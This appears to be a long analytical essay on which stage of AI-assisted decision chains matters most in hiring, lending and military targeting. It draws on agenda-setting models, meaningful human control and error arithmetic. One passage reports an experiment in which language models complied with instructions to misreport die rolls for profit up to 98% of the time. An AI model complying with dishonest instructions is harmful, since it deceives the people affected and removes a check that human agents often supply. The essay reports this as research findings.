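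Two large meta-analyses examine whether people want AI advice. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by half a standard deviation (d = −0.50). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a milder average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21) that varied greatly with context. These findings mostly concern preferences, however, and a reviewer who would rather work without the software may still accept its recommendations when a hundred cases are waiting.

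People also seem more wary of letting AI act for them than of taking its advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was consultation, compared with 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. If recommendations settle many decisions, this caution is partly misplaced.

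### What a high agreement rate means

Aghion and Tirole's model shows why reviewers who approve nearly everything may still affect decisions, although critics often conclude that they decide nothing. In its simplest version, the principal is informed with probability E, and the agent's favourite project is also hers with probability α. Once she has a proposal, she agrees if she is uninformed or if they both want the same project. The agreement rate is therefore (1 − E) + Eα.

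Suppose the underwriters at two lenders each accept 95% of their software's recommendations. The first studies every file (E = 1) and would endorse 95% of the recommendations on their merits (α = 0.95). The second studies one file in ten (E = 0.1) and would endorse only half of the recommendations (α = 0.5), so she accepts the 90% she doesn't study and half of the 10% she does (0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95). An auditor who saw only the agreement rates could not tell the two underwriters apart, even though the first stops every recommendation she should stop and the second lets through 45 bad ones in every hundred.

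Even when people really do agree with an AI, it may not have misled them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists confirmed a diagnosis they had already got right in 82.2% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 9.1%. People may also agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have reached the same answer without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, but physicians still gave that diagnosis in 40.4% of cases when the suggestion was hidden. The suggestion might account for the difference of 16.5 percentage points, but that difference was not statistically significant.

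To find out whether reviewers accept recommendations because the advice is good or because they aren't really checking it, an organisation can ask them to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the two already match can't show whether reviewers relied on the recommendation, so the informative cases are those where they differ. This takes time, however, and reviewers who have committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly.

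An organisation can also test reviewers by planting known errors among the recommendations. If a reviewer approves 95% of the sound recommendations and 95% of the planted errors, she is not checking anything. If she approves nearly all the sound ones but few of the errors, she is making the decisions, even if she rarely objects. Review times are less informative. Spending three seconds on a long file is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read it, but Beck and colleagues found that people spent about 55 seconds on an item whether or not they judged it correctly.

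A more direct test is to withhold the recommendation from a random share of cases and compare the decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) ran a similar test on cases where the AI was inaccurate. Clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI's advice, and 62% when the system withheld advice it rated as unreliable, although withholding advice also led to more missed diagnoses. The recommendation clearly changed clinicians' decisions in those cases. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and recruiters, loan officers and military commanders may behave differently.

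All these tests also cover only the cases that reach a reviewer, not those that the software placed below a cut-off.

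## The case that search and ranking matter most

People who put search and ranking first base their case on the fact that a reviewer can reject any option on a list but cannot choose one that was left off, even with plenty of time, good judgement and no fear of blame. For this reason, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI systems that structure people's choices as decision-makers in effect, even where humans formally make the final decision. Political scientists made much the same argument about town politics in the 1960s.

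### Keeping matters off the agenda

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by examining decisions. He counted people as influential, roughly, if they often initiated important policies or vetoed other people's. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses people who keep an issue from coming up. Those who do this most successfully leave no decision on the issue for an observer to trace to them.

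Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this nondecision-making and took an example from a study of a small town. The school administrators had serious complaints, but rural values prevailed there, few of the leaders were professionals, and the town settled everything by unanimous vote. The administrators therefore never raised their complaints, so there was no request for anyone to refuse.

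Leaving something out need not be deliberate. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control with a general bias in how a community works. Steven Lukes thought the concept still relied too much on deliberate choices. In *Power* (2021, first published in 1974), he argues that an institution's ordinary practices can exclude people without anyone intending it. Ranking software usually fits this description better than it fits the idea of a scheming elite. An employer that sorts 2,000 applications by score and reads only the top 50 has excluded 1,950 applicants without anyone assessing them.

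### The setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, the economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled local referendums on public spending to work out how much a person can gain by controlling what others vote on. An official, the "setter", proposes a budget, and the voters either accept it or fall back on the status quo. The setter, perhaps a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools, knows what the voters want and wants the largest budget that will pass.

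Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 50, the status quo is 0, and she prefers whichever option is closer to 50. If the setter proposes 99, she votes yes, because 99 is 49 away from her ideal and 0 is 50 away. The budget is then almost twice what the voter wanted, although she understands the proposal perfectly and could have vetoed it. Her veto only protects her from outcomes she likes less than a budget of 0, and she slightly prefers 99 to 0.

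More generally, if her ideal is v and the status quo is a lower figure s, she accepts any proposal closer to v than s is, so the setter can get almost 2v − s. If her ideal is 50, raising the status quo from 0 to 30 lowers the limit from 100 to 70, and at a status quo of 50 no increase passes. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of replacing a bridge, where voters will approve more spending if the old bridge is in worse condition.

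A reviewer's status quo is what happens if she rejects everything on the list. A hospital that cannot open a ward without another nurse will take a candidate it would have passed over if it had seen every application. If it could wait another month, it would be in a much stronger position, even with the same software and recruiter.

The recommendation view rests on a different mechanism. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal accepts the agent's proposal because she knows too little, whereas Romer and Rosenthal's voter accepts a proposal even though she is fully informed. More time, better training and clearer explanations would not help the voter. She needs either a second source of proposals or a better fallback.

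The model does make strong assumptions. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The setter has a monopoly on proposals, makes only one, and wants a different outcome from the voter. Ranking software may not be built to favor a different outcome. Suppose the proposal is instead a random number between 0 and 100. The voter still accepts it, but on average she ends up 25 away from her ideal instead of 49. Losing control of the proposals hurts her even when nobody exploits it, but about half of the damage comes from the setter's motive. The model is therefore most worrying where somebody profits from what appears on the list, such as a job site that sells prominent positions.

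The person who makes the final choice can also influence the search. A citizens' commission in New Haven never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. Similarly, a recruiter who accepts nearly everyone her software suggests may be shaping those suggestions, if the software learned from her earlier choices. A low override rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the software controls her choices or has adapted to them.

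### When a panel decides

A committee is more exposed to agenda control than a single reviewer. Suppose three managers are filling a post, and a recruiter decides which options they vote on and in what order. The recruiter's first choice is Adams, followed by Brown, then Cole, and last, leaving the post empty. The managers rank the options differently.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
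| Manager 1 | Empty post | Adams | Brown | Cole |
| Manager 2 | Brown | Cole | Empty post | Adams |
| Manager 3 | Cole | Empty post | Adams | Brown |

The recruiter first proposes Cole, who beats the empty post by two votes to one. Brown then beats Cole, and Adams beats Brown, both by the same margin. The voting ends and Adams gets the job, although all three managers would rather have left the post empty.

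The preferences come from an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which shows that the sequence works even if the voters foresee all of it. In round one, for instance, a majority votes for Cole because rejecting Cole would eventually lead to Brown, and two of the three voters prefer Adams to Brown. With enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite outcome in a wide range of problems, including most of those where voters can disagree on three or more separate dimensions.

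But Ali and colleagues assume voting stops after a known number of rounds, and they cite earlier work in which the setter loses much of her power if the voters can reopen the question indefinitely. This also can't happen to a single reviewer with a veto, provided she thinks ahead, because she can always hold out for the status quo. Hiring panels and loan committees therefore have a reason to choose the order of comparison themselves and to hold a final vote on the original fallback.

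### Position and attention

Ranking a case low can have much the same effect as leaving it out, even when the whole list is available. The chance that a reviewer selects a case is the chance that she examines it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it after examining it. Suppose two applicants are equally good, and a recruiter would accept either 30% of the time after reading the application. If she reads the application ranked first 90% of the time and the one ranked fortieth 10% of the time, the first applicant has a 27% chance of being accepted and the other has a 3% chance, although she judges both by the same standard.

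List order influences experts too. The National Bureau of Economic Research used to announce its new papers in a weekly email, in an order unrelated to their quality. Feenberg, Ganguli, Gaule and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations over the next two years.

Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) uses data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some of its users hotels in random order. People clicked more on hotels near the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it. If reviewers behave similarly, teaching them to judge each case more carefully will do little for cases at the bottom of a list, because reviewers are less likely to open them. These findings apply better to recruiters, who can stop whenever they have enough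 names, than to underwriters who must open every file.

A ranking also leaves out how close the cases were. An applicant who scores 4.31 may be sixty places above one who scores 4.30 because many people have similar scores. A difference too small to defend then determines whose application gets read.

### Why omissions escape accountability

When a bank refuses a loan, the refusal happens at a particular time, the bank keeps a record of it, and the applicant knows, all of which makes it easier to complain. If a bank's software never selects a person for an offer, there may be no moment of refusal, no file to request and no complainant. Kistler and Bhaumik knew that they had applied, but an engineer whose profile did not come up in a recruiter's search probably never learns that the job existed.

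Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the difficulty. They accepted that a nondecision is invisible, but thought researchers could observe the suppressed complaint and the arrangements that suppressed it. In a later book that Lukes quotes, they added that if nobody has even a hidden grievance, an observer cannot tell whether people really consent. Lukes replied that people may lack a grievance because they cannot see any alternative. The engineer's silence is an ordinary case of this, so we cannot tell from it whether the search treated her fairly.

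People do seem willing to blame whoever sets the agenda when they can see who it is. *Pivotal Decision Making Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution* (2024) describes experiments on group decisions in which participants tended to hold the proposer and the member with the most votes responsible, and put much less weight on who held a veto. If that carries over to software, the main reason search isn't blamed is that outsiders don't know what it left out. An employer could change this by recording the search settings, the full list of results and where the recruiter stopped reading.

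### Who proposes and who chooses in AI research

In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) give some unusually direct figures on this division of labour, from a study of how their own team built an AI model. They collected 769 task records from 56 participants. Of the 739 tasks with a clear answer on whether AI was involved, 96.5% involved it. Participants who did the work reported who had proposed each option and who had made the final choice.

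In 567 decisions about methods and parameters, such as how to run an experiment, AI proposed the option and a human chose it 55.4% of the time. AI both proposed and chose the option in another 9.2%, so it proposed the option in 64.6% of the decisions. Humans made the final choice in 85.5%, and in about two-thirds of those cases (55.4 out of 85.5) they chose an option AI had proposed.

An audit that recorded only who approved each method would have shown people firmly in charge. The data show that AI can propose methods and people choose them in a large number of cases, but not how much the proposals influenced the choices. Measuring that influence would require knowing what else the AI considered, how many options it displayed and whether the researcher would have thought of the same method unaided. The participants were also describing their own work on a single project, and may have remembered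 their part in it as larger than it was.

Other figures suggest that they did more than approve. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76.0% moved forward because a person intervened, usually by supplying missing context or diagnosing the problem. People also requested or made substantive changes to more than half of the main AI outputs. AI was much less prominent in proposing goals, where the figure comparable to 55.4% was 16.9%. Guo and colleagues report that most of the AI's proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already fixed.

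This supports the search view less than the headline percentages suggest, because people had limited the options before AI supplied them. But checking those options was becoming harder. Among 22 participants the team followed over four weeks, the median number of AI actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. Guo and colleagues worry that people may eventually become reviewers who can only approve.

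### Does a long list restore the choice?

A recruiter with twenty excellent applicants seems to depend little on her software. She can pick any of them, and the twenty-first would probably have been no better. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) contains a formal version of this objection. It drops the assumption that the setter knows what the voter will accept. A setter who wants a budget of 100 but does not know whether the voter's ideal is 20, 50 or 80 risks rejection by proposing only 100. Under some conditions, for example if lower ideals are more likely than higher ones, the setter does best to offer every budget from 0 to 100. A voter whose ideal is 50 then picks 50, and the setter loses most of its power.

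In the same model, the setter offers less choice when the voter is more likely to share the setter's preferences, because the risk of a veto is then lower. The details may not carry over to software, but a company that sells ranking tools has little commercial reason to widen the list for reviewers who approve almost everything. Reviewers who habitually accept recommendations could therefore get less choice later.

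A long list can also be narrow. Twenty applicants from the same three universities give a recruiter less choice than five with different backgrounds. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people can have an illusion of choice even with many options, if a system has already framed which ones look realistic or desirable. Ji is mainly concerned with life-shaping decisions, such as choosing a career, where people are still working out what they want. A recruiter with a clear job description is less vulnerable to this framing.

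The objection largely succeeds for the employer, though, because if the list contains enough good and varied people, missing another good one makes little difference to the choice. But the person missed has still lost the chance of a job for no good reason. How much search matters therefore depends partly on whether the concern is the quality of the employer's choice or fairness to the applicants.

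### Auditing and repeating a search

Software's shortlists are easier to check than a recruiter's. Someone who skims 2,000 applications by hand also misses people, and usually cannot say afterwards whom she skipped or why. With software, an employer can change one setting, run the same applications again and compare the lists. It can also read a random sample from below the cut-off. Somebody has to narrow down the 2,000 applications, so the fair comparison is with another imperfect way of doing so. If the recruiter would have produced the same shortlist, handing the work to AI has changed little, however much the shortlist affects who is hired.

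Repeating a search helps only if the system and its data stay the same. Communications of the ACM's *Boolean Clashes* contrasts traditional keyword searches of candidate databases with AI searches. In a traditional search, a recruiter joins terms with AND, OR and NOT and can see why each profile appears. In an AI search, a recruiter who specifies New York City for tax reasons may get candidates from Hoboken, New Jersey, and the same search a few hours later may return people from the Hudson Valley. A recruiter who gets such results cannot easily tell which word caused them, though the example does not measure how often this happens.

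Some recruiters respond by running many searches, saving all the results in a spreadsheet and combing through them by hand. This gives them back some control but uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. It also brings back their own biases. Some guess at candidates' gender or race from where the candidates live or studied, to make the pool more diverse.

Auditing works better for ranking than for search. The applications below a cut-off still exist, and anyone with access can open them. Nobody has a complete list of the people a search of the wider world missed, so an auditor has to build one from another source, which will have gaps too. This makes it hard to estimate how many good cases a chain has lost. Even where an audit is easy, an employer that is happy with its hires has little reason to pay for one.

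### Missing a case and acting on the wrong one

The remaining objection is that some mistakes are worse than others. An army that overlooks an enemy depot may find it later, but it cannot undo the deaths if it bombs a house full of civilians. Most people also think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to benefit them. On this view, search could determine more outcomes than any other stage and still matter less than the stages that lead to wrongful attacks.

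The comparison is less clear where the number of places is fixed. If an employer with one vacancy misses the best applicant, it both fails to act and gives the job to someone else. Small losses can also accumulate. One missed interview is a minor harm, but if a hundred employers use the same software, it may pass over the same person a hundred times, and none of them will see the pattern.

In targeting, the objection is right about many missed targets but not all of them, since a rocket launcher that nobody finds may kill people within the hour. The objection is much weaker when the search misses a reason not to attack. Search software finds evidence about a building as well as the building itself. If it retrieves phone intercepts that suggest a weapons store but misses the record showing that displaced families have moved in, the officer sees a convincing but incomplete file, and the families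 die in a wrongful attack that resulted from the missed record.

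## The case that setting the goals and thresholds matters most

The search software may have missed the record of the displaced families because nobody had connected the software to the register that lists them. Somebody chose which records it would cover, probably months earlier and without this building in mind. On the set-up view, the most serious value judgements are choices like this one, made before any case arrives. People decide what the software will predict, how many errors to accept and how long a reviewer will get, and each choice then affects every case.

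### Value judgements made in advance

A lender that wants to predict default must first define it. Suppose it counts anyone who falls 90 days behind within the first year as a defaulter. A borrower who loses her job, misses three payments and later repays everything is then a defaulter, but one who pays on time for thirteen months and then stops for good is not. Software trained on these labels will favour applicants who resemble the second borrower, and an underwriter who sees only the score cannot tell that it does so. The lender makes another judgement when it picks a cut-off score.

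An employer might define success in a job as staying for three years. If women used to leave one department early because its managers treated them badly, hiring software may predict that the next woman will leave early too and give her a lower score. The employer then penalises her for its own managers' behaviour, even though the prediction is accurate and the recruiter followed the scores.

In NATO, the choice of targets starts with politicians and diplomats. Ekelhof (2018) explains in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that the alliance's governing council approves "target sets", broad classes such as air defences, military supplies or political leadership, before military staff begin the formal targeting process. Each target within an approved set must still be lawful. If the council leaves out political leadership, staff have no mandate to propose a minister as a target, however good their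 software is at finding one.

A threshold also implies a view of how bad one error is compared with another, even if nobody discusses it. An officer who thinks the harm of a wrongful strike is twenty times the benefit of a correct one needs to be about 95% sure of the target before striking. A commander who settles for 90% is treating the harm as only nine times the benefit. Analysts can estimate the probability that a target is correct, but they can't determine by measurement whether the ratio should be nine or twenty. The Israeli army therefore made a moral decision as well as a technical one when it reportedly accepted software in Gaza that was wrong about one person in ten.

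### Tracking and tracing

Much of the debate about weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 has promoted since 2013 and applied to each individual attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines the phrase in a way that also allows for control from earlier in the chain, so someone who made a choice months ago could still be in control of what happens now.

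They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition because they cannot act on even a strong reason to leave the house, while someone who has been brainwashed fails the second.

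The first condition for meaningful human control, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons relevant in the circumstances. To test this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what would happen if the facts were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, they ask whether the system would detect children at the target if they were there, and whether it would then behave differently. They also describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Its answers were usually right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

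The relevant reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit even when its passenger is in a hurry tracks the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

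*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a hiring case to which both conditions can be applied. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant named April because his software recommends rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons, and Herbert has good grounds to trust it because it is accredited.

The system fails the tracking condition because its recommendation could change if April were white and had the same qualifications, even though nothing the employer regards as a reason would have changed. Herbert does not satisfy the tracing condition either, since he knows he answers for hiring but does not understand the software. If its developers know its weaknesses but assume employers will check for them, nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van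 den Hoven describe the same gap in the military, between programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Herbert could have spent an hour on April's file without finding the bias, because it shows up only when someone compares many applicants. The employer could have made that comparison before turning the software on, which is a good argument for the set-up view.

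Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. An employer who knowingly chose the software to exclude Black women would satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. In their example, a commander who deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is therefore guilty.

Another difficulty, according to Kozlovski, is that the relevant reasons often do not favour any one option. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist may find that neither is better but that they are not exactly equal. An employer may face the same problem when comparing an experienced applicant with a fast learner. Scoring software still ranks the two applicants, using the weights that its developers or training data gave to each quality. There may then be no correct order to track, which makes it harder to say what tracking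 requires. It also gives more power to whoever sets the weights, because they determine the ranking when the relevant reasons do not.

### The pilot and the compound

Ekelhof spoke with more than fifty military practitioners about how targeting works. Her main example comes from *Autonomous weapons*, her 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog. In it, a pilot flies an F-16 to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already selected the compound, checked the intelligence and the law, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended a bomb. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the compound and presses the release switch when the computer suggests it. The bomb then steers itself by satellite.

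The pilot probably never sees the compound, and doesn't gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful. No autonomous weapon is involved, and a person performs the last step, but if the compound were a school, the pilot would be unlikely to find out. Ekelhof thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control. She asks instead whether the military organisation does, and concludes that control is "distributed" among many people throughout the process.

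NATO doctrine divides that process into six phases. The commander turns political guidance into objectives, staff develop a list of targets for the commander to approve, and specialists match weapons to the targets and estimate civilian harm. The commander then assigns the targets to units, the units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. The debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on finding, fixing, tracking and engaging a target, which belong to the fifth phase. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90% of targeting work.

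This is good evidence that execution can have little influence, but weaker evidence that set-up has much. Ekelhof describes the council's guidance as often "very broad and vague". A target set such as military supplies does not specify any particular warehouse, and analysts may need many months to work out which ones matter. That work is search, ranking and recommendation. Set-up determines which kinds of building the alliance may attack and within what limits, but usually not which specific buildings it attacks.

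Ekelhof's example also suits her conclusion, because the compound cannot move and the staff had time to study it. She notes that a pilot's part in keeping an attack lawful may be very different when a target appears unexpectedly.

### Rules, examples and goals

The way people instruct a machine can also affect what they ask it to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to do so in one of three ways.

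| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered the result of each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Chose what the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

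A second experiment had 801 participants, and those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues had expected more cheating with examples and goals, because these let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. A participant who cheats by rules has to specify, for instance, that the machine should report a six when the die shows a one, while a participant using the dial only has to ask for profit.

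The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the scoring does not fully explain the difference.

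In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They did not ask the machines for significantly more cheating, but the machines complied much more often. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40% of such requests across this experiment and a similar one about tax evasion, even though refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each request was the most effective way to stop the machines from cheating. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

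The results suggest that delegation could give set-up more influence in two ways. A manager who would never write a rule to reject applicants over 50 might still tell the software to minimise salary costs, with much the same effect. And if software also carries out the later stages, there may be no employee to notice and object. But the participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and they acted alone, whereas a manager may have to justify the goal to colleagues. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

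### The problem of many hands

If control is spread from the council to the pilot, each person can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how this problem could arise after an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon. The commander, the supervisors, the manufacturer, the programmers and those who reviewed the weapon could all plead that they had only a limited role and could not predict what it would do. A criminal conviction requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a court might find nobody guilty of what would otherwise be a war crime.

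This problem can arise without an autonomous weapon. If the compound the F-16 pilot targeted was a school, an analyst may have misread one image, a lawyer may have relied on the analyst, and the commander and pilot may have relied on both. Each could have acted reasonably. People also tend to feel less responsible when others share a task, so adding checks can make each person less careful.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that organisations should apply the tracing condition before anything goes wrong. If no one both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, the system is not under meaningful human control, and the organisation can find this out before using it. Operators also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible. A pilot who skips the check may be to blame for a later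 accident, even if it could no longer be prevented. If the pilot did check and the fault was hidden, responsibility may pass to the people who designed or maintained the aircraft.

The people at the top need to know a great deal for this to work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently meet the tracing condition. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including the weapon's accuracy, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. If an armed force names a general as the responsible person without giving the general the knowledge to judge these things, the approval is still empty and only happens at an earlier stage.

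The problem of many hands is also a stronger objection to Ekelhof's distributed control than to the set-up view. A bank's underwriters may make thousands of decisions a year, but the committee that sets the cut-off may have six members and keep minutes. That makes set-up one of the easier stages to trace, as long as somebody made the choice. When an employer keeps the threshold that came with the software, the vendor can say that customers are free to change it, and the employer can say that it never chose the threshold. Requiring a named manager to approve the default would remove the employer's excuse.

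### Whether planning gives enough control

Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that control at the planning stage is too permissive. They criticise the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control over an autonomous weapon when they plan its use. They accept that this may work to a limited extent for targets whose existence and location commanders know in advance. It works badly for weapons that search for targets after launch, especially near civilians, because the situation may change while nobody can intervene.

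Amoroso and Tamburrini would match the degree of human control to the mission. By default, a person should choose the target, perhaps from several that software suggests. For planned attacks, it may be enough for a person to approve a target that the software has selected. For systems that defend people against incoming rockets, such as Israel's Iron Dome, a human veto may be enough. They would allow these exceptions only by international agreement, and would never allow a weapon to select and attack targets with no further human involvement.

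Wood (2026) replies that people can control even such a weapon through the limits they set beforehand. In his example, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and vibration to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. The people who deploy it can keep it away from farms and building sites, use it only at night and restrict how long it operates. A civilian may still die, but Wood argues that this does not show a lack of control. He compares it to a soldier throwing a grenade into a building that turns out to have civilians inside.

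Wood also rejects tracking as a requirement for weapons. A thermostat is under its user's control even though it cannot respond to a moral reason to keep the room warm, such as a visitor's illness. He argues that international law likewise does not require a weapon to respond to moral reasons, because that is the job of the people who use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that by "system" they mean the people as well as the device. They agree with Wood that control need not be close in time to the attack, but they do not think existing targeting procedures are enough to ensure it.

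How well Wood's reply works depends on how long the planners' assumptions hold. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that a civilian bulldozer enters the area where the weapon is operating. Over a full day, the chance rises to about 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴). The same settings therefore give much better control over a one-hour mission than over a day-long one. Wood says that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place, so he and Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree mainly about short missions in fairly empty areas. Hiring and credit software often has no such time limit. A lender may still be using a cut-off it chose before a recession, unless somebody has to renew it by a fixed date.

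Wood goes further and argues that decision-support systems can weaken human judgement more than autonomous weapons do. He says that whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole mission first, while someone who receives a recommendation may defer to it. But this assumes that the planner is careful and the reviewer is not, and a planner with forty missions to prepare by morning may accept the weapon's default settings as readily as a tired officer accepts a proposed target.

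## How to measure what each stage contributes

Whether careful planners or tired reviewers do more to determine an outcome is partly a question of fact, and the views differ on four such questions. The first is how much of the outcome is settled before a person looks at the case. If most of it is, search or set-up probably matters most. The second is whether overrides change outcomes. If reviewers could override the recommendation but hardly ever change a result, the recommendation in effect determines the outcome. The third is whether late checks catch early errors. If they catch most of them, the case for guarding execution is strong. The fourth is whether blame follows influence. The answer would show whether organisations hold the right people to account, but not which stage matters most.

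Researchers have proposed several formulas that reduce influence or responsibility to a single number, but most give a strange answer in at least one simple case.

### Why a late check stops only one kind of error

Suppose a case goes forward only if each of three stages passes it. If the stages wrongly pass shares f₁, f₂ and f₃ of the bad cases they receive, the share of bad cases that gets through all three is f₁ × f₂ × f₃. This product is zero if any one of the shares is zero, so a final check that catches every bad case it receives removes all false positives, however many the earlier stages let through.

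A single mistake at any stage produces a false negative. If three stages wrongly stop shares m₁, m₂ and m₃ of the good cases they receive, the share that gets through is (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃). Suppose a search misses 50% of good applicants, the ranking drops 20% of the good ones it receives, and the recruiter turns down 20% of the good ones who are left. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of good applicants get through. A recruiter who turned down no good applicants would raise this only to 40%, because she cannot choose people she never sees. A search that missed no good applicants would raise it to 64% with the same ranking and recruiter.

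*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) applies this reasoning to grant applications. If the first screen excludes a good proposal, reviewers never see it, whereas keeping a poor one mostly just takes some of their time. The paper therefore judges early screening mainly by recall, the share of relevant proposals that the screen keeps. This is sensible when false positives do little harm and capable reviewers will see them later, but it is dangerous for targeting, where every extra false positive gives the final check another chance to fail and leaves the officer less time to review the other targets.

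Losses can be very uneven across the stages of a real program. *Operationalizing Linguistic Methods through Prompt-Engineering Skills* (2026) tested a five-stage program that looks for new Chinese words on the web. The program kept 16.8% of the words on a reference list. The first stage kept 41.5%, and the last kept 60% of the words that reached it. Together these two stages caused 83.7% of the misses. Based on these figures, the first stage alone caused about 70%, since it removed 58.5 of every 100 words and the whole program missed about 83. If the other stages had kept the same shares, a perfect last stage would have raised the overall share to about 28%, and a perfect first stage to about 40%.

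An organisation can also give good cases a second way to get through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where a project needs every screener's approval, with "polyarchies", where any one screener can approve it. Suppose the employer adds a second search that also misses half of good applicants, and its errors are independent of the first's. Together the searches miss only a quarter, so 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48% of good applicants now get through, more than the perfect recruiter could achieve. But false positives also increase. If each search lets in 10% of unsuitable people, the two together let in 19%.

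### When the checks are not independent

These calculations are exact if each rate describes the cases that reach that stage. Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results can be badly wrong, because it assumes independence, meaning that a mistake at one stage does not make the same mistake more likely at the next.

Suppose targeting software wrongly approves 10% of civilian buildings as targets, and an officer working alone also wrongly approves 10%. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 1% of civilian buildings. If automation bias leads the officer to accept half of the software's wrong proposals, the share rises to 5%, five times the estimate from testing each separately. If the officer accepts all of them, the share is 10% and the officer's review catches none of the software's errors. Even without automation bias, the officer and the software will make many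 of the same mistakes if both rely on the same outdated map.

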